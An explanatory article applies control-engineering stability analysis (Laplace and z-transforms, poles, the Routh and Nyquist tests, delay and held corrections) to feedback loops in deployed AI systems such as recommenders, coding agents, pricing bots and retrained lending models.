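# Laplace-domain stability analysis of AI feedback loops and its limits

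## What is a feedback loop in a deployed AI system?

Control engineers use Laplace-domain stability analysis to determine whether a disturbance in a feedback loop, such as one in a machine or circuit, will die away or grow. The Laplace transform turns the loop's differential equation into an algebraic one, and the roots of one polynomial, called poles, determine the outcome. The method may also be relevant to deployed AI systems, because much of what such a system outputs affects its later inputs. A recommender learns from clicks on items it selected, and a coding assistant reads the error messages its own code produced.

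A feedback loop is an arrangement in which a system's output affects its own later input. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) describe two or more systems connected so that each influences the others. They warn that reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular in this arrangement, so one has to analyse the systems as a whole. Their early example is the centrifugal governor of the 1780s. When a steam engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards, a linkage closes the throttle, and the engine slows. Disconnecting the linkage turns this closed loop into an open one.

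The same model can run open-loop or closed-loop. A translation program that translates a document and keeps nothing from it runs open-loop. If people post its translations on the web and its developer later collects them as training text, it runs closed-loop, even though nobody changed the program itself.

### A loop with one number in it

Suppose a video service always sets the day's share of cooking videos in a viewer's feed to ten percentage points plus 0.8 times yesterday's share. Yesterday's share matters because those videos drew clicks, which the service counts. The state of a loop is the set of numbers needed now to predict what it does next. Here the state is one number, today's share.

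An equilibrium is a state that the loop, once there, reproduces. In this feed it is 50 per cent, since 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. In general, if the rule is x(next) = c + g·x(now), the equilibrium is c/(1 − g), provided that g is not 1. Subtracting the equilibrium from both sides removes the constant c and leaves a rule for the deviation d alone:

d(next) = g · d(now), and so after n rounds d = gⁿ · d(start).

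The factor g is the loop gain, the number by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small disturbance. Suppose a holiday pushes the share ten percentage points above equilibrium. The deviation then changes as follows for three values of g, with c adjusted so that 50 per cent remains an equilibrium.

| Round | g = 0.8 | g = 1.0 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
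| 2 | 6.4 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 10 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 61.9 |

An equilibrium is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. The loop does this when g = 0.8. When g = 1.2, it stays at equilibrium only if nothing disturbs it, because even a small disturbance keeps growing. When g = 1, a disturbance neither shrinks nor grows, so the ten points from the next holiday add to the ten from the last.

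The right-hand column also leads to impossible values. At g = 1.2, the share would pass 100 per cent on the ninth day and reach 112 per cent on the tenth. In a real feed, the share has to stop growing before that, so the multiplying rule can hold only near the equilibrium. A loop gain above 1 is good evidence that the loop will leave the equilibrium, but not of where it will end up.

### How an AI system's output returns

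An AI system's output can return to it along at least four paths. The durations below are orders of magnitude for a single round, not for how long the loop keeps running.

| Path | What returns | What carries it back | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and tools | the model's own text, results of its tool calls | the software around the model | seconds to hours |
| Other agents | prices, messages, altered files | a market, a message channel, shared code | minutes to days |
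| Users | clicks, purchases, new requests | people and their habits | days to months |
| Retraining | records that the deployment produced | data collection and a new training run | weeks to years |

The quickest feedback path runs through a language model's context window, the text it receives at each step. For example, a coding assistant repairing a failing program writes a change, runs the tests, gets an error message and uses that message to write the next change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe such an agent as a closed loop that moves in steps. Its state is the full context window plus any lasting memory. The surrounding software, which they call the harness, selects which part of the state the model receives, runs the tools, filters the results and writes them into the state for the next step. The model alone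 keeps nothing between steps, so on their account the harness closes the loop.

Not everyone would call this a closed loop. The online essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* counts a model with fixed weights as possibly closed-loop if memory or context changes its behaviour. A reader commented on the essay that a model fed its own text is merely autoregressive (it predicts each piece of text from the pieces before), and that a closed loop also needs some evaluation of the output to be fed back. That requirement is reasonable if the concern is a system that improves itself, but it is too strict for stability analysis, because a disturbance can grow around a loop that includes no evaluation.

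Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for the pace of this path in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median turn, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A turn can contain many rounds, so a single round often takes only seconds. The loop can also continue after a turn ends. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely across many sessions, and *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026) points out that an agent that stores its own output in memory may reuse it in many later decisions. The number of rounds matters a great deal when g is close to 1. A gain of 1.01 multiplies a disturbance by about 1.1 over ten rounds and by about 21,000 over a thousand.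 At ten seconds a round, a thousand rounds take less than three hours.

When two programs each use the other's output as input, the loop gain depends on both. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of an out-of-print book about flies on Amazon, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. His post, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), explains that once a day one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later the other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The first rule is ordinary undercutting. The second also makes sense if, as Eisen guessed, the seller did not own the book and would have had to buy the rival's copy to fill an order. Together the rules multiplied the price by 1.268 a day. Over ten rounds that is a factor of 10.8, which accounts for the more expensive copy's entire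 rise from about $2.2 million to its peak of $23.7 million. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, evidently because someone had noticed.

Loops between agents now run faster than that. Simon Willison quotes the developer of Spawn, a game-building service where one AI files bug reports and other agents change the live code, shipping new versions every hour. People may also be less involved. Goldman (2026) reported a claim by the head of the coding company Cursor that a swarm of agents had worked on a web browser for a week with no human intervention.

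Users feed output back more slowly, by changing their behaviour in response to it. A reader whose news app favours one side of a dispute may come to lean that way and click accordingly. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish this from a second effect that requires no change of mind. The time a person spends on an item depends on whether the app offered it, so viewing time feeds the app's earlier choices back to it even when the person's interests stay the same. The second effect can appear the same day, while opinions and habits presumably take longer to change, which is why the range for this path is so wide.

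The slowest feedback path changes the model itself through retraining. A bank that trains a lending model on repayment records has data only on the people it lent to, so this year's refusals affect next year's training data and, through it, next year's refusals. Retraining creates a loop only if the model's decisions affect the new data. Otherwise, Pagan and colleagues regard the system as open-loop with memory. One example is a rain forecasting model retrained every month on rainfall records, because its forecasts do not affect the rain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a loop's effects sometimes become observable only after the model has been in use for some time.

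The slowest feedback path need not take weeks to years. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) describes infrastructure in which operators swap adapted models in and out of a running service and continuously update the documents that agents retrieve. As these practices spread, the slowest and fastest paths will become harder to tell apart.

One product can contain all four paths. A shopping assistant reads its own earlier messages, reacts to competitors' prices, shifts what customers want and supplies the data for its successor. When the paths run at sufficiently different speeds, an analyst can study a fast loop while treating slow quantities as constant, such as the model's weights, which do not change during a 45-second turn. When two paths run at similar speeds, the analyst has to study them together.

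### The sign of the feedback

Feedback is positive when a disturbance comes back with the same sign and negative when it comes back reversed. In the one-number loop, this is the sign of g. A loop of either sign can be stable or unstable, although introductory material often links the sign to stability. SERC's teaching page *Equilibrium, Stability, and Behavior over time* (2006), for example, links negative feedback to stable equilibria and positive feedback to unstable ones, which is fine as a first intuition.

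The cooking feed with g = 0.8 has positive feedback and is stable. A microphone near its own loudspeaker can behave the same way. The MIT lecture notes *Signals and Systems* give the stability condition as a combined gain below one, so the loudspeaker howls only if someone turns the volume up past that point. Below it, positive feedback amplifies by a finite amount. If the service adds one extra point of cooking videos every day, the feed's equilibrium rises by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points.

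Negative feedback can become unstable through overcorrection. Suppose a navigation app reports that a road is ten minutes slower than usual, and drivers avoid it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls such loops self-negating, because people's reactions prevent the outcome that the model predicted. If the reaction is moderate, with g = −0.5, the road becomes five minutes quicker than usual, then two and a half minutes slower, and traffic gradually returns to normal. If too many drivers react, with g = −1.2, the deviations in minutes are 10, −12, 14.4 and −17.3, so each report leads to a larger deviation in the opposite direction. This loop is therefore stable if and only if g is between −1 and 1.

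Pagan and colleagues also caution against judging stability by the sign of the feedback, but they go too far when they write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, those whose responses add and scale with their inputs. This is true of a system that keeps its value perfectly when left alone. Feeding back a fraction k of the value then multiplies any deviation by 1 + k each round, and 1 + k exceeds 1 for every positive k. The cooking feed keeps only what comes back through the loop, so its multiplier is g. When g is 0.8, the loop is linear, positive and stable.

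In everyday speech, "negative" often means harmful, which adds to the confusion. Pagan and colleagues cite a work that uses "negative feedback" for a loop in which prison cuts people off from finance and so raises reoffending. An engineer would call that loop positive because it reinforces itself.

### Stable and good

A stable feedback loop returns to a particular state after a small disturbance, whether or not that state is desirable. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated platform of 1,000 users, 496 from one group and 504 from another. The first group is on average much more interested in a certain item, and users leave if the platform does not recommend it to them. Each newcomer belongs to the first group with a probability equal to that group's current share, on the assumption that people attract others like themselves. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk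 to 89 members, and its share then held steady. They interpret this as a locally stable equilibrium, so small disturbances would not bring the missing users back.

In another version of the simulation, the platform initially underestimates one group's interest. Each recommendation produces new data on what people actually click, and the error shrinks towards zero. This loop also settles, and in this case that is desirable.

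Including the goal in the definition of stability does not fully remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues call an agent's run stable if its expected distance from the set of states that satisfy the goal never increases. By this definition, an agent that repeats the same failed command forever is stable if it stays the same distance from success.

The cooking feed's stability was easy to judge because its state was one number and its gain never changed. But a conversation history is not a number, and users may react differently next month than they do today. Which of the loops along these four paths, if any, can an analyst judge with the pole test, and what is lost by applying it to the others?

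## How do pole locations decide whether a loop is stable?

The cooking feed had one number that changed once a day, and its loop gain g determined whether a disturbance died away. In many loops, quantities change continuously and several parts in a row each respond late, so no single multiplier describes a trip round the loop. Engineers developed the pole test for such loops. It starts from a linear differential equation, which relates quantities to their rates of change. The poles it yields are the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink. Loops that change in separate steps need a counterpart, the z-transform.

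### Turning rates of change into algebra

The Laplace transform of a signal y(t) that starts at time 0 is

Y(s) = ∫₀^∞ y(t) e^(−st) dt.

Here s is a complex number σ + jω, where j is the square root of −1. If y(t) = e^(pt), the integral equals 1/(s − p) when the real part of s is larger than the real part of p. The transform therefore turns an exponential with rate p into a fraction that is infinite at s = p.

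The transform also turns differentiation into multiplication. Integrating by parts gives

∫₀^∞ y′(t) e^(−st) dt = [y(t) e^(−st)]₀^∞ + s ∫₀^∞ y(t) e^(−st) dt = sY(s) − y(0).

The bracket is zero at its upper limit because, for large enough σ, the factor e^(−st) shrinks faster than y(t) grows. If the system starts at rest, y(0) is also zero, so the transform of y′ is sY(s). A second derivative gives s²Y(s), and so on. Physicists usually prefer the related Fourier transform. Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, gives several reasons why engineers use the Laplace transform instead. The relevant one here is that the decaying factor keeps the integral finite even when the output grows, so the Laplace transform covers unstable systems too.

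Consider a thermometer in a bath. Its reading y moves towards the water temperature u at a rate proportional to the gap, so y′ = r(u − y). Transforming both sides gives sY = r(U − Y), and hence

Y/U = r/(s + r).

This ratio is the thermometer's transfer function. For a linear time-invariant system that starts at rest, the transfer function is the transformed output divided by the transformed input. "Time-invariant" means that the system's rule doesn't change over time. The thermometer's transfer function becomes infinite at s = −r, and a value of s where this happens is called a pole.

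Suppose r is 2 per minute and the water suddenly becomes one degree warmer. The transform of a constant 1 is 1/s, so the reading's transform is 2/(s(s + 2)), which splits into 1/s − 1/(s + 2). The inverse transform is 1 − e^(−2t), the number of degrees the reading has risen after t minutes. The pole at −2 corresponds to the term e^(−2t), so the gap between the reading and the water temperature shrinks at a rate of 2 per minute.

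### Closing the loop

When one part feeds the next, their transfer functions multiply. In a negative feedback loop, a forward path G produces the output Y, a return path H carries it back, and the loop subtracts the result from the input U. The forward path therefore receives E = U − HY and delivers Y = GE. Eliminating E gives

Y/U = G/(1 + GH).

Boyd notes in *Dynamic analysis of feedback* that the same formula holds for constant gains. Here, however, G and H are complex numbers that depend on s.

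The formula resembles c/(1 − g), the equilibrium of the cooking feed. One trip round this loop multiplies a signal of the form e^(st) by −G(s)H(s), where the minus sign comes from the subtraction. This factor is the loop gain for that signal, so the denominator, 1 + GH, is again one minus the loop gain. Textbooks often drop the minus sign and call GH itself the loop gain. When 1 + GH = 0, the loop gain is 1, so e^(st) returns unchanged and can continue with no input. These values of s are the poles of the closed loop, with an exception discussed below.

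Now take a forward path K/(s + 1)³ and a return path H = 1. The forward path consists of three stages in a row, each following the one before it as the thermometer follows the water, with r = 1. The gain K sets how strongly the loop reacts to a deviation. MIT's *The Dynamics of Feedback Systems* suggests a three-stage amplifier as a real case. The closed-loop transfer function is K/((s + 1)³ + K), and its poles are the roots of the characteristic polynomial

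s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1 + K.

### One exponential for each pole

A ratio of polynomials whose denominator has the roots p₁, p₂ and p₃ splits into partial fractions c₁/(s − p₁) + c₂/(s − p₂) + c₃/(s − p₃), if the roots are distinct and the numerator has the lower degree. Each fraction is the transform of an exponential, so in time the response is

y(t) = c₁e^(p₁t) + c₂e^(p₂t) + c₃e^(p₃t).

The input and the starting state affect the coefficients, while the loop alone fixes the rates. For K = 1 the polynomial factors into (s + 2)(s² + s + 1). A brief kick at the input then produces

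y(t) = ⅓e^(−2t) + ⅓e^(−t/2)(√3 sin 0.87t − cos 0.87t).

The first term comes from the pole at −2. The second comes from the pair −0.5 ± 0.87j. The real part sets how fast the oscillation fades, and the imaginary part sets its frequency. If a pole p occurs twice, the response also includes a term of the form t·e^(pt), which still decays to zero when p has a negative real part.

A loop is stable only if every pole has a negative real part. A single pole with a positive real part makes the loop unstable, because its term eventually outgrows all the others, however small its coefficient. This can happen even without an input. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* notes that the noise in any physical system is enough to start the growth.

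The poles of the three-stage loop satisfy (s + 1)³ = −K. For positive K, one pole is −1 − K^(1/3) and the other two have real part −1 + ½K^(1/3), which is negative when K is below 8. For negative K, the rightmost pole is −1 + |K|^(1/3), which is negative when K is above −1.

| K | Poles | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1 and −2 ± 1.73j | grows without swinging, 2.7-fold per unit of time |
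| 1 | −2 and −0.5 ± 0.87j | nearly gone after one oscillation |
| 6 | −2.82 and −0.09 ± 1.57j | oscillates, shrinking by 31 per cent a cycle |
| 8 | −3 and ±1.73j | oscillates at constant size |
| 64 | −5 and 1 ± 3.46j | oscillates, growing sixfold a cycle |

For a constant signal, s is zero and the loop gain is −K, so the lower limit, K = −1, is the same limit as g = 1. A loop with K = −0.8 reinforces itself but is stable, like the cooking feed. The navigation app's corrections became unstable once g fell below −1. The upper limit on K allows corrections eight times as strong in this loop, because its stages respond gradually and smooth out quick swings.

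Three stages are also the fewest that can make corrective feedback unstable here. With two, the condition is (s + 1)² = −K, whose roots −1 ± j√K stay in the left half-plane for every positive K.

### Poles on the boundary

At K = 8 the poles ±j√3 lie on the imaginary axis. After a disturbance the loop oscillates forever at constant amplitude, with a period of about 3.6 time units. Some authors call this marginal stability. MIT OpenCourseWare classifies it as unstable, because it defines a stable system as one that produces a bounded output for every bounded input. A bounded input that oscillates at the loop's own frequency would produce an output whose amplitude grows in proportion to time. The loop also fails the test of returning to equilibrium.

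A pole at zero is the version without oscillation, and disturbances simply add up, as in the feed with g = 1.

No real loop stays exactly on the boundary for long, because any drift in K moves the poles to one side. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, oscillator designers therefore place the poles slightly to the right of the axis so that the oscillation starts by itself, and add a nonlinearity to stop its growth.

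### Unstable modes that cancel out

The poles of a transfer function can all be stable while a signal inside the loop grows. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) gives perhaps the simplest example. The process is 1/(s − 1), whose output grows as e^t without control, and the controller is (s − 1)/s. The factor s − 1 cancels in their product, leaving 1/s, so the closed loop from the goal to the output is 1/(s + 1). When an operator changes the goal, the output moves smoothly to its new value.

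A disturbance that enters between the controller and the process gives a different result. Its transfer function to the output is s/((s + 1)(s − 1)), so a constant push of size 1 produces an output of ½(e^t − e^(−t)), which grows to about 74 after five time units.

The cancellation does not remove the growing mode. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, shows that feedback leaves a cancelled pole where it was. The pole remains one of the system's natural rates, but the path from goal to output does not excite or reveal it. Slightly imperfect cancellation would expose it. If the controller were (s − 1.01)/s, the closed loop would have a pole near 1.005 that also appears in the response to a new goal. Its coefficient there would be only about 0.0025, so the response would still look fine for a short while.

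For a loop of two parts, Dahleh and colleagues therefore prescribe checking four transfer functions, from an input added at each part to the output of each part. All four are needed because a mode can be absent from any three of them. Alternatively, one can list every quantity in the loop as x, with the rule x′ = Ax, where A is a matrix of constants. The eigenvalues of A are the numbers λ for which some nonzero x satisfies Ax = λx, and they include every rate of growth in the loop, even those missing from some of the transfer functions.

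*The Dynamics of Feedback Systems* describes a motorised car that balances a pendulum upright. With suitable settings, every pole of the pendulum's angle has a negative real part. The car's position has an additional pole at zero, so small random disturbances make the car wander until it runs off the end of its track. Someone who recorded only the angle would see a stable system until then. Similarly, a team that monitors only one output of a deployed AI system, such as its click rate, could miss a drift in another quantity.

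### The Routh test

For most loops, the roots are harder to find than in the three-stage example. Polynomials of degree five or more have no general formula for their roots in terms of the coefficients. The Routh test, from the 1870s, uses only the coefficients to count the roots with positive real parts.

The first two rows of the Routh array contain the coefficients in alternation. For each later entry, the analyst cross-multiplies entries from the two rows above and divides by the first entry of the row directly above. For s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1 + K this gives

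| Row | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | 1 | 3 |
| s² | 3 | 1 + K |
| s¹ | (3·3 − 1·(1 + K))/3 = (8 − K)/3 | 0 |
| s⁰ | 1 + K | |

The number of sign changes down the first column equals the number of roots with positive real parts. There are no sign changes when K is between −1 and 8. Above 8, the third entry turns negative, which makes two sign changes and therefore two growing modes, the oscillating pair. Below −1, only the last entry is negative, so one mode grows. At K = 8, the third row is zero, and the row above it gives 3s² + 9 = 0, so s = ±j√3.

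Positive coefficients don't guarantee that all of a cubic's roots have negative real parts. At K = 64, the polynomial is s³ + 3s² + 3s + 65, and two of its roots have real part 1, so the loop is unstable.

Computers can now find the roots of any polynomial whose coefficients are known numbers, so Boyd considers the test important only when a coefficient contains an unknown such as K. In Boyd's example, a heated plate with three lags of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, the test shows that the loop is stable for gains between −1 and about 10. Within that range, Boyd calls a gain of 2 or 3 "about right" and notes that the temperature swings undesirably above about 5.

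### The Nyquist criterion and safety margins

The Nyquist criterion gives the same limit by tracking how an oscillation changes as it travels around the loop. Setting s = jω describes a pure oscillation at frequency ω. The three stages together multiply its size by K/(1 + ω²)^(3/2), and each stage delays it by an angle of arctan ω. At ω = √3, each stage delays it by 60 degrees, for a total of 180 degrees, or half a cycle. This delay inverts the oscillation and the subtraction inverts it back, so it returns in step with itself at K/8 times its original size and sustains itself when K = 8.

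For the full criterion, the analyst plots the complex number G(jω)H(jω) over all frequencies ω, including negative ones, and counts the closed curve's clockwise turns around −1. Adding the number of poles of GH with positive real parts gives the number of closed-loop poles with positive real parts. This works because, as s travels once clockwise around the right half of the complex plane, 1 + GH circles zero once clockwise for each zero it has there and once anticlockwise for each pole it has there.

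In the three-stage loop, GH has no poles in the right half-plane, and for positive K its curve crosses the negative real axis at −K/8. The point −1 lies outside the curve while K is below 8. Once K exceeds 8, the curve circles −1 twice, which again gives two growing modes.

A loop can be stable even when an oscillation at some frequency returns in step and larger than before, because a steady oscillation can persist unaided only if it returns at exactly its original size. Checking for a larger return therefore cannot replace the counting. *The Dynamics of Feedback Systems* analyses a loop that is stable for gains up to about 10, unstable from there to about 10,000, and stable again above that.

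An engineer can apply the Nyquist criterion without a formula for G or H. They can feed oscillations into the open loop, measure how they come out, and draw the curve from the measurements.

The curve also shows how close a stable loop is to instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the curve reached −1, and the phase margin is the additional lag that would bring it there, measured at the frequency where GH has size 1. In the three-stage loop the gain margin is 8/K, so at K = 6 it is only 1.33, and the phase margin is about 10 degrees. MIT OpenCourseWare recommends a gain margin of at least three and a phase margin between 30 and 60 degrees, while Bechhoefer accepts a factor of two and at least 45 degrees. A gain of 2.67 meets both standards, with margins of 3 and 48 degrees, so an engineer following them would use only the lowest third of the positive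 gains that the pole test permits.

The lags limit the stable gain to 8. When *The Dynamics of Feedback Systems* adds an element that in effect makes one of the three stages ten times faster, the highest stable gain rises to 24.2.

### Delay

A stage like the thermometer starts responding at once but takes time to finish, whereas a pure delay of length T outputs an exact copy of its input T later. Delaying a signal by T multiplies its transform by e^(−sT). For a steady oscillation at angular frequency ω, this factor has size 1 and angle −ωT, so the delay does not weaken the signal, but its phase lag increases with frequency without limit.

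Dividing the phase margin in radians by the frequency at which it is measured gives the additional delay a loop can tolerate. With K = 6, the three-stage loop has a margin of 10 degrees, or 0.18 radians, at a frequency of 1.52, so an additional delay of 0.12 time units makes it unstable. With K = 2.67, the loop can tolerate a delay of 0.88. The Routh test cannot produce these figures because e^(−sT) is not a ratio of polynomials.

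Delay matters even in a loop with no other lags. Suppose a team corrects a bias x in a model's outputs, working from reports that are T weeks old, at a rate proportional to the bias in the reports:

x′(t) = −k x(t − T).

Trying x = e^(st) gives the characteristic equation s + k e^(−sT) = 0. Without delay the only root is −k, and the bias dies away. With delay there are infinitely many roots, and the loop is stable only if all of them have negative real parts (Nishiguchi, 2021, *Stability region and critical delay*).

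One need not find them all. Any root with a non-negative real part satisfies |s| ≤ k, so none can arrive from infinity on the unstable side. As T increases from zero, stability can end only when a root reaches the imaginary axis. Shi, in *Reaction-Diffusion Models and Bifurcation Theory*, finds that moment by setting s = jω. The real and imaginary parts of the equation become

cos ωT = 0 and ω = k sin ωT.

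At the smallest delay that satisfies both, ωT = π/2 and ω = k. The loop is therefore stable when kT is between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57), and Nishiguchi's theorem confirms that it remains unstable at longer delays.

If the team corrects at a rate of k = 0.5 per week, the critical delay is 3.14 weeks. When reports are two weeks old, kT is 1 and the loop is stable, although it overshoots. The bias oscillates with a period of about nine weeks, and its swings shrink to less than a quarter of their size each cycle. When reports are four weeks old, kT is 2 and the loop is unstable. The period is 15 weeks and the swings nearly double in size each cycle, even though each correction is a reasonable response to the report it is based on.

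The onset and period of oscillation help to recognise such a loop in data. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) states that oscillation begins when kT exceeds 1/e, about 0.37, well before the loop becomes unstable. At the stability limit, the period is four times the delay.

The team can correct more gently, get its reports sooner, or add an immediate correction, −a x(t). *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) notes that in a loop with fixed coefficients, this term never makes a stable loop unstable. By Nishiguchi's formula for the critical delay, setting a = 0.2 per week raises the limit from 3.14 to 4.3 weeks, so the loop with four-week-old reports becomes stable. If a is at least k, no delay can destabilise the loop.

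The sign of the delayed term changes the picture completely. Suppose a habit x fades at rate a, while a recommender retrained on old data revives it at rate k:

x′(t) = −a x(t) + k x(t − T), with a and k positive.

The characteristic equation is s + a = k e^(−sT). If k exceeds a, the right side is larger at s = 0 and the left side is larger for large positive s. The two sides must be equal somewhere in between, so a positive real root exists at every delay T. If k is smaller than a, no root can have a non-negative real part, because |s + a| would be at least a while |k e^(−sT)| would be at most k. Whether this loop grows therefore depends only on whether k exceeds a.

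Delay does slow the growth. With a = 0.4 and k = 0.5 per week, a deviation doubles about every 7 weeks without delay and about every 20 weeks with a four-week delay. The slower growth leaves more time to notice the problem, but only a smaller k or a larger a stops it. In the correcting loop, by contrast, a longer delay can itself cause instability.

### The assumptions behind the test

Every derivation so far has used linearity, which lets us split the transform of a sum into separate terms and the response into separate exponentials. For a nonlinear loop, the poles describe only a linear approximation near an equilibrium.

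Pole analysis also requires the rule to stay fixed. A constant k can move outside the integral in the Laplace transform, but a changing k(t) cannot, so there is no transfer function of this kind and no fixed set of poles. *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (Berezansky, Braverman and Domoshnitsky, 2026) reviews stability tests that allow the coefficient and the delay to vary. For a single delayed term, as in the delayed correction loop, the bound drops only modestly, from π/2 to 3/2. For the team that corrects at 0.5 per week, this lowers the delay limit for guaranteed stability from 3.14 weeks to 3. With several delayed terms whose strengths and delays all vary, the bound is 1.

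A signal must grow no faster than some exponential, or its Laplace integral has no finite value for any s. Signals in a linear loop with a fixed rule meet this condition whenever the inputs do, but signals in a nonlinear loop may not. For example, the solution of x′ = x² with x(0) = 1 becomes infinite at t = 1.

Finally, the state has to be a finite list of numbers, which makes the characteristic equation a polynomial with finitely many roots. A pure delay is the one exception used here. To predict the correction loop, the team must know the bias at every moment of the past T weeks, which is why the loop's characteristic equation has infinitely many roots. The analysis still works because this record enters the equation only through the factor e^(−sT).

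## What changes when the loop moves in separate steps?

Most deployed AI loops advance in separate steps. An agent's context grows when a tool returns a result, a conversation moves on with each turn, and a lending model changes when the bank releases a new version. A differential equation needs a rate of change at every instant, so a rule from one step to the next, like the cooking feed's, suits these loops better. The z-transform does for such rules what the Laplace transform does for differential equations.

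### The z-transform

Let t count steps. The z-transform of a signal x(t) that starts at t = 0 is

X(z) = x(0) + x(1)/z + x(2)/z² + x(3)/z³ + …

where z is a complex number. If x(t) = λᵗ, this is a geometric series, and its sum is z/(z − λ) whenever z is larger in absolute value than λ. The transform of a power of λ is therefore infinite at z = λ, much as the Laplace transform of an exponential is infinite at its rate.

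Shifting the signal one step ahead changes its transform to x(1) + x(2)/z + x(3)/z² + …, which equals zX(z) − z·x(0). Apart from the starting-value term, the shift multiplies the transform by z, just as differentiating a signal multiplies its Laplace transform by s.

Suppose the cooking feed also receives an outside push u(t) each day, so that its deviation follows d(t+1) = g·d(t) + u(t). Starting from rest, the transforms satisfy zD = gD + U, and the transfer function is

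D/U = 1/(z − g).

The pole is the loop gain itself. The condition that g lie between −1 and 1 was already a pole test.

### Several numbers in the state

With several numbers in the state, the rule becomes x(t+1) = Ax(t), where x lists the deviations from equilibrium and A is a matrix of constants. Transforming both sides gives

(zI − A)X = z·x(0),

where I is the identity matrix. This equation has a unique solution unless zI − A has no inverse, which happens exactly when z is an eigenvalue of A. The eigenvalues are therefore the poles, and each eigenvalue λ contributes a multiple of λᵗ to the response. A repeated eigenvalue can also contribute terms such as t·λᵗ, which still die away when λ is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

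The loop returns to equilibrium from every starting point if and only if every eigenvalue of the matrix has an absolute value below 1, which means it lies inside the unit circle in the complex plane. The largest of these absolute values is the matrix's spectral radius, so the condition is a spectral radius below 1.

For example, suppose the viewer's interest in cooking changes along with the feed. Let x be the deviation in the feed's share of cooking videos and y the deviation in interest, on the same scale:

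x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.4y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.3x(t) + 0.6y(t)

The eigenvalues solve (z − 0.5)(z − 0.6) − 0.12 = 0, which gives 0.9 and 0.2. If a holiday raises the share by ten points and leaves interest unchanged, the share's deviation after t days is 4.3·0.9ᵗ + 5.7·0.2ᵗ. The second term nearly vanishes within two days, but the first takes about 22 days to fall to a tenth of its initial size. If the feed and the interest did not affect each other, a deviation in either would fade faster. If the 0.4 rises to 0.7, the spectral radius becomes 1.01 and the loop is unstable, even though every entry in the matrix is below 1.

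### From the half-plane to the circle

Bechhoefer derives the z-transform from the Laplace transform of a signal that someone reads at regular intervals h. Readings of e^(st) at times 0, h and 2h are 1, e^(sh) and e^(2sh), which are successive powers of

z = e^(sh).

If s = σ + jω, then z has absolute value e^(σh) and angle ωh. A negative σ puts z inside the unit circle, a positive σ puts it outside, and the imaginary axis maps to the circle. With K = 1, the three-stage loop of the previous section had a pair of poles at −0.5 ± 0.87j. For h = 1, they map to points 0.61 from zero, well inside the unit circle.

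Two frequencies that differ by 2π/h give the same z, so readings can show the wrong frequency. Engineers call this aliasing. Suppose traffic to an assistant rises and falls once a week and a team measures it every eight days. The readings show a 56-day cycle that does not exist, and the team might adjust the assistant in response. Avoiding this takes at least two readings per cycle of the fastest oscillation present.

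A stepping loop can also behave in ways that a continuous loop of the same size cannot. For example, the value in a one-number stepping loop with g = −0.5 changes sign every round, which the solution of x′ = px never does.

### Holding a correction too long

The relation z = e^(sh) applies to a loop that acts continuously but is measured at intervals. If the loop instead acts only at intervals, its poles are different.

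The continuous loop x′ = −kx is stable for every positive k. Suppose the team that corrects a bias x in a model's outputs now gets up-to-date reports, but reviews them only every h weeks. At each review it sets a correction of −k times the bias it has just measured, and it leaves that correction in force until the next review. Engineers call this a zero-order hold. Over one interval the bias changes by −kh times its starting value, so

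x(t+1) = (1 − kh)·x(t).

The pole is 1 − kh, which lies inside the unit circle only when kh is between 0 and 2.

| kh | Factor per interval, continuous correction | Factor per interval, held correction | Held loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | decays smoothly |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | decays smoothly |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | reaches equilibrium in one step |
| 1.9 | 0.15 | −0.9 | overshoots every time, shrinks slowly |
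| 2.3 | 0.10 | −1.3 | overshoots and grows |

At k = 0.5 per week, the limit on the review interval is four weeks. A team that reviews every five weeks turns a bias of 10 into −15 and then 22.5. Each correction starts in the right direction, but the team keeps applying it long after the bias has changed sign.

When kh is between 1 and 2, the loop is stable, but it settles only by swinging hard from one side to the other. Bechhoefer calls the pole in this range a "ringing pole" and advises against it for that reason. His rule of thumb for replacing a continuous rule with a stepping one is an interval at least ten times shorter than the fastest dynamics that matter, and preferably 20 to 30 times shorter. The team's correction acts on a time scale of 1/k, or two weeks, so an interval ten times shorter means a review every 1.4 days. At that interval, kh is 0.1, and the held and continuous loops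 barely differ.

Old figures tighten the limit. If each review relies on the bias measured at the previous one, the rule becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − kh·x(t−1). A delay of one step divides a transform by z, so the characteristic equation stays a polynomial:

z² − z + kh = 0.

The Routh test still works after a substitution. Setting z = (1 + w)/(1 − w) maps the inside of the unit circle to the left half of the w-plane, and the polynomial becomes (2 + kh)w² + (2 − 2kh)w + kh. For a quadratic, the Routh test requires all three coefficients to have the same sign, so the loop is stable when kh is between 0 and 1. Relying on figures one review old cuts the longest safe interval from four weeks to two.

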